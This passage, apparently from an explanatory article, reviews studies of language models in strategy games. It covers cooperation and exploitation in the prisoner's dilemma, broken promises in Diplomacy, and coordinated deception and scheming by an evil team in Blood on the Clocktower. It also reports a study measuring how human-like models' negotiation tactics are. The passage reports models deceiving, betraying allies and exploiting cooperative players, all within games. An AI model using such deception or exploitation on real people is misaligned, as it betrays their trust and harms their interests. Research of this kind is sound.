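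The same companies' models behaved very differently in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes a study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in that game. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when opponents took advantage of them, Claude played flexibly, and Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players. In Duffy's Diplomacy games, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of broken promises of the four models tested.

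These studies tested different models from each company and used different games, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it hard to regard honesty or ruthlessness as a fixed trait of a company's models. A model that cooperates in a simple repeated game might still betray an ally in Diplomacy, where it is prompted to conquer Europe.

More recent models also appear better at coordinated deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team tries to avoid discovery. Patel reports that the models carried out creative joint schemes and could uncover each other's conspiracies, but were still limited in long-term strategy. Evil players in that game know their teammates from the start, whereas a model playing Diplomacy would also have to work out who its real allies were and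 when they might turn on it.

### Negotiating like a person

Language models may also use different negotiating tactics from people. Li and colleagues, whose study of human games linked more negotiation to gains in supply centers, gave three fairly small models 1,000 situations from those games. The models had to reply to another player's last message. The researchers then counted the same eight tactics in the models' replies and in the human messages, and calculated a distance:

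distance = √(sum over tactics of [model's rate per sentence − human rate per sentence]²)

Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, negotiated most like people. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning negotiated least like them, differing most in how often it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three models fell short of people in expressing personal thoughts and offering reassurance. Li's group suggest that training focused on mathematics and coding may make a model less able to negotiate like a person, though one such model is little evidence for a general rule.

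Further training on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender had gained supply centers made all three models more like people, especially in building rapport, giving compliments and apologizing. The models still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance.

The distance measures how often a model uses each tactic, not whether the timing is right. A model could apologize as often as people do, but to players who weren't upset. The trained models also didn't play full games, so nobody knows whether sounding more human would help them win allies or supply centers.
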